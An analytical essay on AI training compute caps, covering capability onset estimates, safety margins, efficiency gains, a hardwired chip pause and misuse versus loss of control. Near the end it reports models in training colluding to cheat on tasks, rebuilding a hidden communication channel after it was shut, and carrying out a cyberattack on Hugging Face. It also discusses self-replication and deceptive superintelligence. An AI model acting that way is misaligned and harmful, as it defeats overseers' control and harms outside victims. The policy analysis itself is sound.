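The lag depends on the test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agrees with AISI that GLM-5.2's cyber ability is similar to that of Opus 4.6. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds its overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind overall. GLM-5.2 did much worse on harder cyber tests. It scored 21% on a test of building attacks from known flaws in Chrome, against 57% for Mythos Preview. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 often managed the early stages of long attacks but completed none of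 them.

If the pass mark is one complete takeover of "The Last Ones" in ten attempts, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro both fail. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average, and V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once, apparently the first open-weight model to do so. By training compute, the largest model that failed is therefore V4-Pro, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the smallest that passed is Kimi K3, at perhaps 1.0 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That suggests an onset level between about 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP with mid-2026 methods.

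This range is less precise than it looks. It depends on a guess about how much text Kimi K3 was trained on, and a single success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The difference in average steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 is stronger than GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2 also did better than V4-Pro in AISI's tests despite having used less pretraining compute, if the estimates are right. If the pass mark were matching Opus 4.6 on short tasks, GLM-5.2 would be the success with the least compute and V4-Pro the failure with the most, so the lower end of the range would be above the upper end. This happens when differences in data and methods matter more than differences in compute. GLM-5.2's success still sets an upper limit on the compute needed, but V4-Pro's failure doesn't help set a lower one.

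### Estimates for the five targets

For biological weapons, cyberattacks and replication, the table gives an easy pass mark, which some models have met, and a harder one closer to what a cap is meant to prevent. All the compute figures are estimates. "Not yet" means no known model has passed at or below the stated level.

| Target and pass mark | Evidence of failure | Evidence of success | Onset level (FLOP) | Confidence |
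|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons: outscore virologists on written questions | None with known compute | Beam, 3.3 × 10^24 before reinforcement learning | At most 3 to 7 × 10^24 | High |
| Weapons: clearly help novices in a laboratory | gpt-oss-120b, 5 × 10^24 | None | Not yet at 5 × 10^24 | Low |
| Cyber: take over a small, undefended network | DeepSeek V4-Pro, 9.7 × 10^24 | Kimi K3, perhaps 1 to 2 × 10^25 | About 1 to 2 × 10^25 | Fairly low |
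| Cyber: take over a hardened network | GLM-5.2 on long attacks, 7 × 10^24 | GPT-6 Astra, compute unknown | Unknown | Low |
| Replication: copy itself to an easy target | None with known compute | Qwen3.6-27B, perhaps 5 × 10^24 | At most about 5 × 10^24 | Medium |
| Replication: survive real defences | Closed models of 2025, compute unknown | None | Unknown | Low |
| Automated AI research | gpt-oss-120b, 5 × 10^24; no sign of it in Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | None | Not yet at 5 × 10^26 | Low |
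| Superintelligence | Every known model, up to Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 | None | Not yet at 5 × 10^26 | High for past models only |

The figure for Qwen3.6-27B assumes that the model uses all 27 billion parameters for each token and was trained on as much text as V4-Pro. A lower pass mark, like the one in the Fudan experiments, would give a lower figure. The smallest model that passed there has 14 billion parameters, and its training took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP if it used as much text as Llama 3.1-405B's.

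The evidence on automated AI research is thin because OpenAI did not try to make gpt-oss better at it. The company tested the ordinary model on fixing software, reproducing its own engineers' code changes and replicating published AI papers. The model came within two points of o4-mini on the code changes, but OpenAI judged it below its High threshold. Wallace and colleagues thought a little more training was unlikely to change this. The only evidence that Grok 4, trained with a hundred times as much compute, also falls short is that nobody seems to have reported that it can do AI research on its own.

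The method therefore gives no upper limit on the compute needed for automated AI research or superintelligence. "Not yet at 5 × 10^26" describes only the models trained so far, with the methods of their time. It does not prove that a developer with better methods would need more compute. The closed models of 2026 cannot be used to raise the level in the table unless their compute figures are published.

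The three easy pass marks all have onset levels of 2 × 10^25 or less, and two of them may be 5 × 10^24 or less. Each estimate could be off by a factor of two or three, so these results are too imprecise to show whether a cap aimed at biology should be lower than one aimed at cyber.

The clustering is also partly an effect of the method. Most open-weight models with published figures were trained with a few times 10^24 FLOP, so the first success is likely to appear at that level. A smaller model built with the same methods might have passed too, if anyone had trained and tested one.

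### How the estimates can go wrong

Weak testing makes a capability appear to need more compute than it does, which could lead to a cap too high to prevent it. The ordinary version of gpt-oss scored zero on long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After retraining, it beat the expert baseline. A tester relying on the first score would have recorded a failure at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the model already had the capability.

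Testers rarely put as much effort into other companies' models. OpenAI did not retrain the open-weight models it compared with gpt-oss, and AISI made no special effort to improve the performance of the ones it tested. Even the wording of a prompt can affect scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without the prompt its developer recommended.

The number of attempts also matters. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level hacking puzzles. That many attempts would probably alert the defenders of a live network, but an attacker searching a private copy of some software for flaws could make them unnoticed. Cheaper models make repeated attempts more affordable. At advertised prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts at AISI's network with V4-Pro ($1.19 each) for the price of one with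 Opus 4.5 (about $85).

Leaving out post-training has the opposite effect. It understates the compute of a model that passes, so the onset level looks too low. DeepSeek, for example, first trains separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trains a single model to imitate them. A full count would include the compute for every specialist, but the formula 6 × parameters × tokens covers only the pretraining they started from.

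Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. If a small model passes a test only because it learned from a model trained with a hundred times as much compute, its own training compute seriously understates the compute needed to develop the capability from scratch. The smaller figure is still relevant to a treaty because the larger model already exists and developers can use it to train other small models.

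Distillation does not always help. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on an early o3's successful solutions to hacking puzzles, and gpt-oss's score did not improve. But they used few puzzles, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in reasoning and tool use. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind US models at building attacks. A model that imitates a stronger one may pick up its easier skills and miss the hardest, but neither case establishes this.

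The largest gap is the missing training-compute data for closed models. GPT-6 Astra took over a hardened network, so its training compute would set an upper limit for one of the most important rows in the table, but OpenAI has not published it. Outside estimates are a poor substitute. Where Epoch AI has inferred a model's compute from its benchmark scores, it would be circular to use that estimate to find the compute at which a score first appears.

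Finally, a test may not match the harm. Models can probably take over an undefended network or answer virology questions at a lower compute level than they can attack a well-run company or help a novice in a laboratory, so a cap based on the easier test would be lower than needed to prevent the harm. A cap could also be too high if a model that fails the test can still cause harm in a way the testers did not consider.

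### Predicting an onset level in advance

A treaty meant to prevent automated AI research or superintelligence must set its compute cap before any model passes a test for these capabilities, so the cap has to be based on a prediction. MIRI identifies two possible starting points, both of which try to relate training compute to real abilities.

Pimpale and colleagues (2025) study how benchmark scores relate to compute. If scores have risen steadily with compute, one can extend the curve to the pass mark to estimate the compute needed to reach it. This may work for hacking puzzles or virology questions, on which models have already been scored. It is much less useful for superintelligence, since no existing benchmark has a score that would show a model was superintelligent.

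Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) start from the idea that a model could presumably do a task if nobody could tell its work from a human expert's over the whole length of the task. Scaling laws, which forecast a model's error in predicting text, might therefore also forecast how long its writing could pass as human.

As a simplified example, suppose a model's average error per token is 0.01 above the lowest possible error, measured in natural logarithms. Each token then gives a perfect judge 0.01 units of evidence on average. The judge needs ln 20, or about 3 units, to be 20 times more confident that a person wrote a text than that the model did, which takes about 300 tokens.

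If the gap shrank to 0.0003, the judge would need about 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a research paper. A scaling law would then give the compute needed to reach that gap. The result would be closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because a model might do good research without writing exactly as people do. The calculation also requires estimating the lowest possible error, which nobody can observe directly.

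Both approaches assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI argues that this assumption makes precise forecasts unworkable today, but that better ones might become possible if a treaty largely stopped progress in both. Those forecasts would come too late to help set the first cap, but they could help members revise it. Until then, the estimates can quickly go out of date. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's base version matches the base version of V4-Pro with at most a third as many active parameters.

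### Onset level and safety margin

An onset level is not yet a cap. Drafters also need a safety margin, the factor by which they set the cap below the estimated onset level:

cap = estimated onset level ÷ safety margin

Setting the cap below the estimated compute level allows for the chance that the estimate is too high. This margin should be larger when the evidence is weaker or the harm is worse. A distant capability can therefore justify a lower cap than a near one, even though the distant capability probably takes more compute.

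The next table shows this with invented numbers. In both columns, the true onset level has a 90% chance of falling within the stated range and equal chances of falling above or below it. The calculation assumes the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten.

| | Near target | Distant target |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess of onset level | 10^25 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
| 90% range | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | 10^24 to 10^32 |
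| Margin that leaves a 5% chance of a cap set too high | 3 | 10,000 |
| Resulting cap | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Margin that leaves a 1% chance | about 5 | about 450,000 |
| Resulting cap | 2.1 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^22 |

The best guess is that the distant target takes a thousand times as much compute as the nearer one, but its cap is less than a third as high. If states accept only a 1% chance of error for the distant target because the harm would be irreversible, its cap falls below 10^23 FLOP, which is less than the training compute of nearly all current language models.

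Better evidence can reverse the order. If research narrowed the range for the distant target to between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP, a margin of 100 would leave the same 5% chance of error, and the cap would rise to 10^26. The size of the cap therefore depends less on how far off superintelligence is than on how certain we can be about that distance.

The formula also helps explain how the 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP proposals can serve the same aim. If the best guess for superintelligence were 10^28 FLOP, the two caps would leave margins of 10,000 and 10. Neither proposal gives an onset level, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap between the caps reflects different estimates of the danger point and how much reflects different levels of caution.

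People with different targets can also arrive at the same cap. If the target is a model that outscores virologists, dividing Beam's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by a margin of about 3 gives a cap of 10^24. The invented distant target also gives 10^24. States could sign a treaty with that figure for either reason, then disagree about whether to change it when new evidence arrived. A laboratory trial showing that models that outscore virologists do not help novices would be a reason to raise the cap if the concern were biology, but not if it were superintelligence. A treaty that recorded a target, an onset level and a margin would at least make clear which evidence should change the cap.

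## How long a cap set for one capability keeps blocking it

A cap set below a capability's onset level blocks that capability only temporarily, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. They design networks that learn more from each token, find better ways to adjust the parameters, and choose better training text. Once these improvements lower the onset level to the fixed cap, a developer can train the model that the treaty was supposed to prevent without breaking the treaty.

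In 2012 a network called AlexNet did far better than earlier programs at recognising what a picture shows. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with one forty-fourth of the training compute, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. At that rate, a cap at a tenth of AlexNet's training compute would have blocked networks of its quality for a little over four years. The compute needed to match a given language model has fallen faster, but nobody is sure how much faster.

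### Three estimates of the rate

In the most cited estimate, Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold each year. Their data cover only pretraining from 2012 to 2023, so the estimate leaves out most of the gains developers have since made from reinforcement learning and reasoning.

A year later, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had not been tested on the same ones. Their central estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. They consider their results higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them, though a range that wide would be consistent with many different estimates.

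MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of ability, it fits a line over time through the models that reached that level with the least training compute. These lines show the compute required falling by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. MIRI calls this "catch-up" progress because it concerns reproducing an ability that already exists.

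Critics in the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* think the figure is too high. Later models may have seen the test questions in training, or their developers may have optimized for the tests. Later models also do more reasoning before they answer, which shifts some compute from training to running the model rather than saving it. But Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, agrees that threefold is too low for catch-up progress.

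Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. A treaty drafter therefore has to plan for a range of rates.

Which part of the range applies probably depends on the capability the cap is meant to prevent. When a model with some ability already exists, other developers can copy its methods, train on its outputs and aim at the tests it passed. A developer trying to build the first superintelligence can't do any of this. MIRI's range is therefore more relevant for help with weapons or attacks on networks, where models already have part of the ability. For superintelligence, the lower estimates may be a better guide, though no one has measured how the onset level of an ability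 falls before any model has it.

### A cap of 10^24 FLOP after two years

If efficiency improves at a steady rate, the effect on a cap is simple to calculate:

compute first needed for the same ability = cap × (yearly improvement)^years

The table applies this to a cap of 10^24 FLOP. It also shows how long the onset level takes to fall to a cap set 10 or 1,000 times below it, which is how long the safety margin lasts.

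| Yearly improvement | After two years, a run at the cap does what first needed (FLOP) | A margin of 10 lasts | A margin of 1,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 × 10^24 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6× | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 16× | 2.6 × 10^26 | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60× | 3.6 × 10^27 | 7 months | 1.7 years |

After two years of progress at the slowest rate, a developer training at the cap could match the results of a run about the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro's that used the methods available when the cap began. At the fastest rate, the developer could match a run seven times the size of Grok 4's that used those same methods.

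Training a model that can take over a small, undefended network seems to require about 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP with mid-2026 methods. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore keep that ability out of new models for two to three years if the required compute falls by a factor of 3 each year, but for only seven to nine months if it falls by a factor of 60. Negotiating the treaty could easily take longer than those seven to nine months.

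These calculations assume that algorithmic progress continues at its old pace under a cap, and it might not. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and prove. If future ones do too, a cap would slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. But developers, and the AI systems that help them, would also shift towards methods that suit small training runs.

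### More ability without a larger training run

Post-training is the most direct way around a cap on new models, because it starts from an existing model. Even a limit as strict as MIRI's proposed 10^23 FLOP would leave enough compute to train a model with 40 billion active parameters, like GLM-5, on roughly 400 billion more tokens. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check each answer immediately, so post-training probably adds most to offensive cyber capability and automated AI research. A program can test in seconds whether an attack worked or code runs faster, while checking advice about growing a virus may take weeks in a laboratory.

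A developer can also use more computation when the model runs, by letting it reason for longer or try again. A model with a 1-in-20 chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 attempts. This helps an attacker who can retry unnoticed, and an AI researcher who can test each idea and keep the best. It helps much less when a novice's difficulty is handling cells. A replicating system would also gain little, because fewer machines can host a copy that needs more computation.

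Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can transfer an ability to a smaller model. This matters most for replication, because a small model can spread to more machines, and for weapons advice, because knowledge from a guarded model could end up in one that anyone can download. Distillation can't directly produce a superintelligence, because there is no superintelligent model to learn from. A cap that held would also prevent developers from building stronger models to distill, so the gains from distillation should shrink once developers had used what the existing models could teach.

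A developer may be able to exceed that limit by combining the three methods. It could run a model with a hundred times the usual computation, keep only the answers that pass a check, and train the model on those. The model would then find some of the same answers with the usual computation, and the developer could repeat the process with the improved model. Each round might need little training compute. How far this can go is unknown, but it should go furthest in mathematics, programming and hacking, where answers are easy to check.

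### Who has to succeed before the cap fails

The important number for a cap against misuse is what the capability would cost the people who might misuse it. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so a capability with an onset level of 10^25 FLOP would initially cost about $10 million. If chip prices stayed the same, two years of progress would reduce this to $1.1 million at 3× a year, $39,000 at 16× and $2,800 at 60×.

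At the last of these rates, the capability would need less than 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is too little for MIRI's agreement to require any approval or monitoring. The table's column for a margin of 1,000 also shows how long the compute requirement would take to fall from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP. After that, a developer could legally train the model without telling anyone, and publishing it would make it available to everyone.

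*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes a compute cap that leaves people free to run existing AI systems. If catastrophically dangerous systems were developed, inspectors might also have to monitor how people run models, and that monitoring would have to cover even small clusters of chips.

Still, a cap against misuse can do some good even as it gradually fails. Each year that training a model with a dangerous ability costs $10 million instead of $39,000, few criminal groups can afford it, and DNA suppliers have another year to improve their screening or companies to repair their networks.

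MIRI's Aaron Scher argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* that a superintelligence built anywhere threatens people everywhere. If he is right, a cap meant to prevent superintelligence fails once a single violator builds it, even if the cap stops all the others. It therefore has to stop the best-equipped violator, which may be a state with thousands of hidden chips and good researchers.

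Suppose training a superintelligence took 10^27 FLOP when a treaty began. A hidden site of 10,000 H100s would then need just over three years to do it. If efficiency improved sixfold in the first year, a run started at the end of that year would take about six months, or about three months if the site had also doubled its chips.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines the hardware half of this problem in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Even if both countries complied, their stocks of chips would keep growing during the pause. A country that began cheating late in the pause would therefore advance faster than one that cheated at the start, and the other country would have less time to notice and respond. Cheaper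 monitoring and a faster response would make the pause last longer.

The forum post *AI breakout time* gives another reason to set the cap well below the dangerous capability. It predicts that the last fifth of the way to that capability will take less time than the fifth before it, because existing models already help to build their successors. If the cap were high, a violator would have only this last, fastest stretch left to cover.

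### Lowering the cap on a schedule

To keep blocking the capability, the cap would have to fall as fast as the onset level. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, the cap after two years would be 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP if that level falls 3× a year, 2.8 × 10^22 at 6×, 3.9 × 10^21 at 16× and 2.8 × 10^20 at 60×. One H100 at peak speed could perform 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP in just over three days.

How low a cap can usefully go depends on chip tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that chips are easier to divert, for example in transit, when fewer are needed. But they find no particular cluster size at which tracking stops working, because so few companies can make the parts. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan does most of the advanced packaging. Tracking may therefore work for caps that take hundreds of chips to exceed, but it would not stop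 someone who needs a single chip and bought it before the treaty.

States would also have to choose a schedule for lowering the cap without knowing how fast the onset level was falling. If they lowered the cap sixfold a year and the onset level actually fell sixteenfold, a tenfold margin would run out in a little over two years. If the onset level fell only threefold a year, the cap would be four times lower than necessary after two years and would needlessly forbid useful models. Annual tests of the best models near the cap could correct the schedule, but a correction after a failed test would come too late for a model whose parameters were already public.

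A falling cap suits a superintelligence treaty better than one meant to block help with weapons. Members of a superintelligence treaty could start with the cap far below the compute superintelligence would need, then use up that margin slowly while they measured how fast the needed compute was falling. The easier weapons abilities seem to need only a few times 10^24 FLOP today, which leaves almost no margin.

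### Slowing the research

States could instead try to slow the fall. The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose also covers work that would make the treaty harder to verify. *The Closing Window* includes a similar rule and gives distributed training methods as an example, since they would let a developer spread a run over many small sites.

Even a partly successful ban would help a lot. If it cut yearly progress from sixteenfold to threefold, a margin of 1,000 would last more than six years instead of two and a half. Enforcers could achieve this without catching every violator, because much of today's speed comes from thousands of people working openly, sharing results and testing ideas on large clusters.

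*We need a hardware moratorium now* objects that nobody can control the spread of ideas, papers or code, so states should control hardware. This is right about published methods, because a ban can't make people forget them, and catch-up progress may depend heavily on them. It is less convincing about methods that nobody has found yet, particularly if finding them takes large experiments that inspectors could see.

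Epoch AI suggests that most of the efficiency gains may come from better data rather than new algorithms, which would make them harder to restrict. An inspector could recognise a project to redesign how networks learn, but someone who cleans up a collection of chemistry papers or writes good programming exercises may be doing ordinary work that also makes models more efficient. A research ban broad enough to cover such work would reach far beyond AI laboratories.

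Restricting research therefore seems more useful against superintelligence, which probably requires new discoveries, than against AI help with weapons, which may require only known methods and better data.

### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed to build the limit into the chips. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but lack some operations that training needs. Some of these chips could have a single approved model built permanently into their circuits. States would register the old chips, check how their owners used them, and phase them out as replacements arrived.

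Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that a pause in AI development could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Their confidence is based on the scale of frontier training. Fithian says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which would be very hard to disguise as something else.

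But if efficiency improved by only 3× a year, it would improve about 59,000-fold in a decade, and two chips could then train a model as capable as Astra in the number of months Astra took on 100,000. Even with inspectors who could reliably find any secret group of 100 chips or more, the pause would keep Astra-level training out of reach for ten years only if efficiency no more than doubled each year. For a run ten times as large as Astra's, efficiency could improve by up to about 2.5× a year. Both limits are below the lowest of the three estimates for language models.

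The proposal addresses this by removing the tools of research along with the tools of production. Without training-capable chips, few people could test new training methods, so efficiency might improve much more slowly than it has. The researchers would allow scientists to use such chips for declared work at some internationally governed sites, which would need close supervision because research there could also make training more efficient. The decade is therefore plausible only if states find nearly all the old chips and efficiency gains slow sharply. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge part of this in the Mint version of their essay, warning that an incomplete census of existing chips could undermine the pause and that more efficient training could make cheating easier to hide.

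Inference-only chips would also block most post-training and distillation, since both adjust a model's parameters in the same way as the original training. But they would make it cheaper to use more computation when running existing models. People who fear superintelligence might accept that tradeoff, while those who worry about cyberattacks would have to make sure that the approved models could not carry them out.

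The hardwired pause protects least against small biological models. The proposal concedes that training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect. Training Evo 1 took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which one H100 at peak speed could perform in five months, and a more efficient successor would need less.

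## Misuse or loss of control as the reason for a cap

People who fear misuse want to keep a dangerous capability from spreading, but could accept a few well-guarded models that have it. Those who fear loss of control want no model to have it, because they think even the guarded ones are dangerous. A cap that most states obey can therefore do a lot to keep a capability from criminals, but it may do nothing to prevent superintelligence if a single state breaks it.

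*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (MIRI, 2025) rates four government strategies on both dangers. In one, the US government races to build advanced AI and keeps sole control of it. The paper rates the risk of misuse under this strategy as low and the risk of loss of control as high. Someone worried only about terrorists could therefore support this project, even though it is the one that people worried about superintelligence most want to stop.

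### Four questions for each target

The table asks of each target capability whether a cap has to prevent it from existing or only from spreading.

| Target | Can the harm occur before release? | Can it be undone? | Is there a remedy for a model already trained? | Can one violator defeat the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Yes | Not if it escapes control | Disputed | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Disputed | Partly | Disputed |
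| Autonomous replication | Yes | Disputed | For closed models only | Disputed |
| Help with biological and chemical weapons | Rarely | Not the deaths | Yes, mostly outside the model | Only if the model gets out |
| Offensive cyber capability | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Only if the model gets out |

A model's advice on weapons rarely does harm before the model is released, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. The exceptions would be if a thief or a dishonest employee used the advice. However, unreleased models have already carried out cyberattacks, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

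Society can recover from a pandemic or a wave of cyberattacks, although the deaths and the leaks of secrets are permanent. The effects of automated research may last longer. Switching off the AI systems that do a company's research would not erase the methods they had found or remove any hidden goal they had planted in a later model. Whether the company could repair the damage would depend on how early it noticed.

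Whether people could regain control of a self-replicating AI depends on how well its copies hide. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be impossible. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* uses a scale from deviation through bounded to strict loss of control. Replicators as weak as the ones researchers have tested would probably be hard but not impossible to remove. The argument that humanity gets no second chance applies only where regaining control is impossible.

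A remedy would work on a superintelligence only if people could contain a system that plans and deceives better than they do, and nobody can test this without building one.

How much harm a single violator could do depends on the capability. A state that secretly trains a model good at virology and keeps it secure has not helped any terrorist. If it publishes the parameters, everyone has the capability, and the other states' compliance has only delayed this. One violator could also release a self-replicating AI, but how far it spread would depend on the defenders. Automated research at a single laboratory would be enough to defeat the cap only if its AI researchers could keep accelerating progress on the chips it already has, and the evidence does not settle whether they could.

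Superintelligence is the clearest case for preventing a capability from existing, and help with weapons for preventing one from spreading. Offensive cyber capability has features of both, because it can cause harm before release but people can usually repair the damage.

### Misuse has the better evidence

People already misuse AI regularly. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them, more than half, to malicious actors. These figures are little guide to how severe the incidents were.

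Misuse is also easier for governments to understand. They already have police, intelligence services and treaties to deal with people who make weapons or break into networks. A minister can support action against terrorists who use AI without taking a view on whether an AI system could have its own goals.

Governments can also measure the danger by comparing what people achieve with and without a model. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains these comparisons using ladders and gates in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (CSIS, 2026). A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The actor's ladder is the money, skill, equipment and contacts it already has, and AI can supply some of what is missing.

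The same model can leave a novice far below the level of capability needed to cause a given harm, yet take a well-equipped laboratory past it. That threshold reflects how hard the harm is to achieve, not its severity. An official who knew which of the necessary capabilities an actor still lacked could decide which defence would help most.

Misuse is a weaker reason for a training cap than for action in general, because a cap removes only the help that AI gives to people trying to cause harm.

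The spread of open-weight models is still the best argument for a cap to prevent misuse, since no one can steal or copy a model that was never trained.

### Loss of control is harder to stop after training

Restricted release, DNA screening and faster software repairs all take effect after someone has trained a model. If a model can do serious damage inside the company that trains it, the safest time to stop it is before training.

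The attack on Hugging Face shows how much can go wrong at that stage. CSIS cites a timeline in which OpenAI accidentally gave models in training some impossible tasks weeks before the attack. The models used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating, though nobody had told them to carry out cyber operations. OpenAI discovered the coordination only after it caused an outage. The company fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack.

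No rule about releasing models would have applied to any of this. OpenAI found the problem itself, but that did not prevent the attack because the company chose to continue. Supporters of a cap can argue that a company in the middle of an expensive training run is badly placed to decide whether to stop it.

Even so, a law requiring better isolation and monitoring might have prevented this attack without limiting training. A training ban is necessary only against models that would defeat good precautions, and nobody has yet shown that such a model exists. The case for a ban on these grounds is therefore strong if such models are coming, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence of misuse.

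### Resilience as the alternative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject both misuse and loss of control as reasons for restricting AI development. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, but over decades and under human control.

They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. They argue that with fewer developers, more products would depend on the same few models, so an attacker who found a flaw in one could exploit it widely, much as computer worms spread through Windows machines in the 2000s. Only the staff of a few companies would have the access needed for serious safety research. The policy also depends on keeping the capability scarce,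 so one leak or a cheaper training method could defeat it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would instead invest in resilience, society's capacity to deal with harm. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish an advertiser from a fraudster. They would therefore rely mainly on defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which also work against criminals who do not use AI.

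Their argument about concentration is stronger against the policies they list than against a cap that binds everyone, because such a cap would not select a few trusted developers. It could still concentrate AI if it had exemptions, or if companies could keep using large models they trained before it took effect, since new rivals could not legally train equally large ones. Miotti's 2023 draft avoids the second problem by also banning the possession and use of existing models above the limit.

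Kapoor and Narayanan return to misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, while AI has no such physical bottleneck. Treaty supporters would answer that advanced chips are a bottleneck, at least for very large training runs.

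The same essay warns that nonproliferation can provide at most a few months before other developers catch up. That is a problem for a country that restricts only its own companies. If all states obeyed a cap, frontier capabilities would also advance more slowly, so other developers would have less to catch up with.

### Where resilience works

Cybersecurity is the best example in favour of resilience. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person can match. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these tools became central to defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, when teenagers could bring down leading websites, and that AI puts schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in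 the short run.

Hugging Face had to defend itself with Chinese models because it could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The article attributes this to limits on the models' cyber abilities that the US government had made the companies impose before release. CSIS reports that AI let Hugging Face reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. The limits on released models therefore hindered the victim without stopping the attackers, which were running inside OpenAI.

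This is good evidence against relying on restricted release, but weaker evidence against a cap on training. A low enough cap would have prevented both the attacking models and the defensive tools that Hugging Face wanted. Whether that is a good trade depends on how quickly defenders can use better tools to make repairs.

Resilience alone is a less convincing answer to biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and that controls on materials and equipment will work against it whether or not attackers use AI. But if AI lets more people attempt an attack, a control that fails one time in a hundred will let more attacks through. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against.

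Resilience also needs money and competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done too little, partly because it is hard to get many agencies and organisations to work together. States should therefore compare a cap with the defences they are likely to build, not the ones they could build in theory. But this difficulty is no reason to expect a cap to be easier, since a treaty would need even more cooperation.

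### Is loss of control too speculative?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but more measurements settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the probability reflects how events might unfold and further observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty.

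Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to notice a dangerous system early. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a system pretends to behave well, Narayanan and Kapoor see this as an engineering problem that developers can study by examining the model's internal workings.

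They therefore think governments should reduce the uncertainty before restricting people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They prefer measures that would help, or at least do no harm, if their own predictions were wrong.

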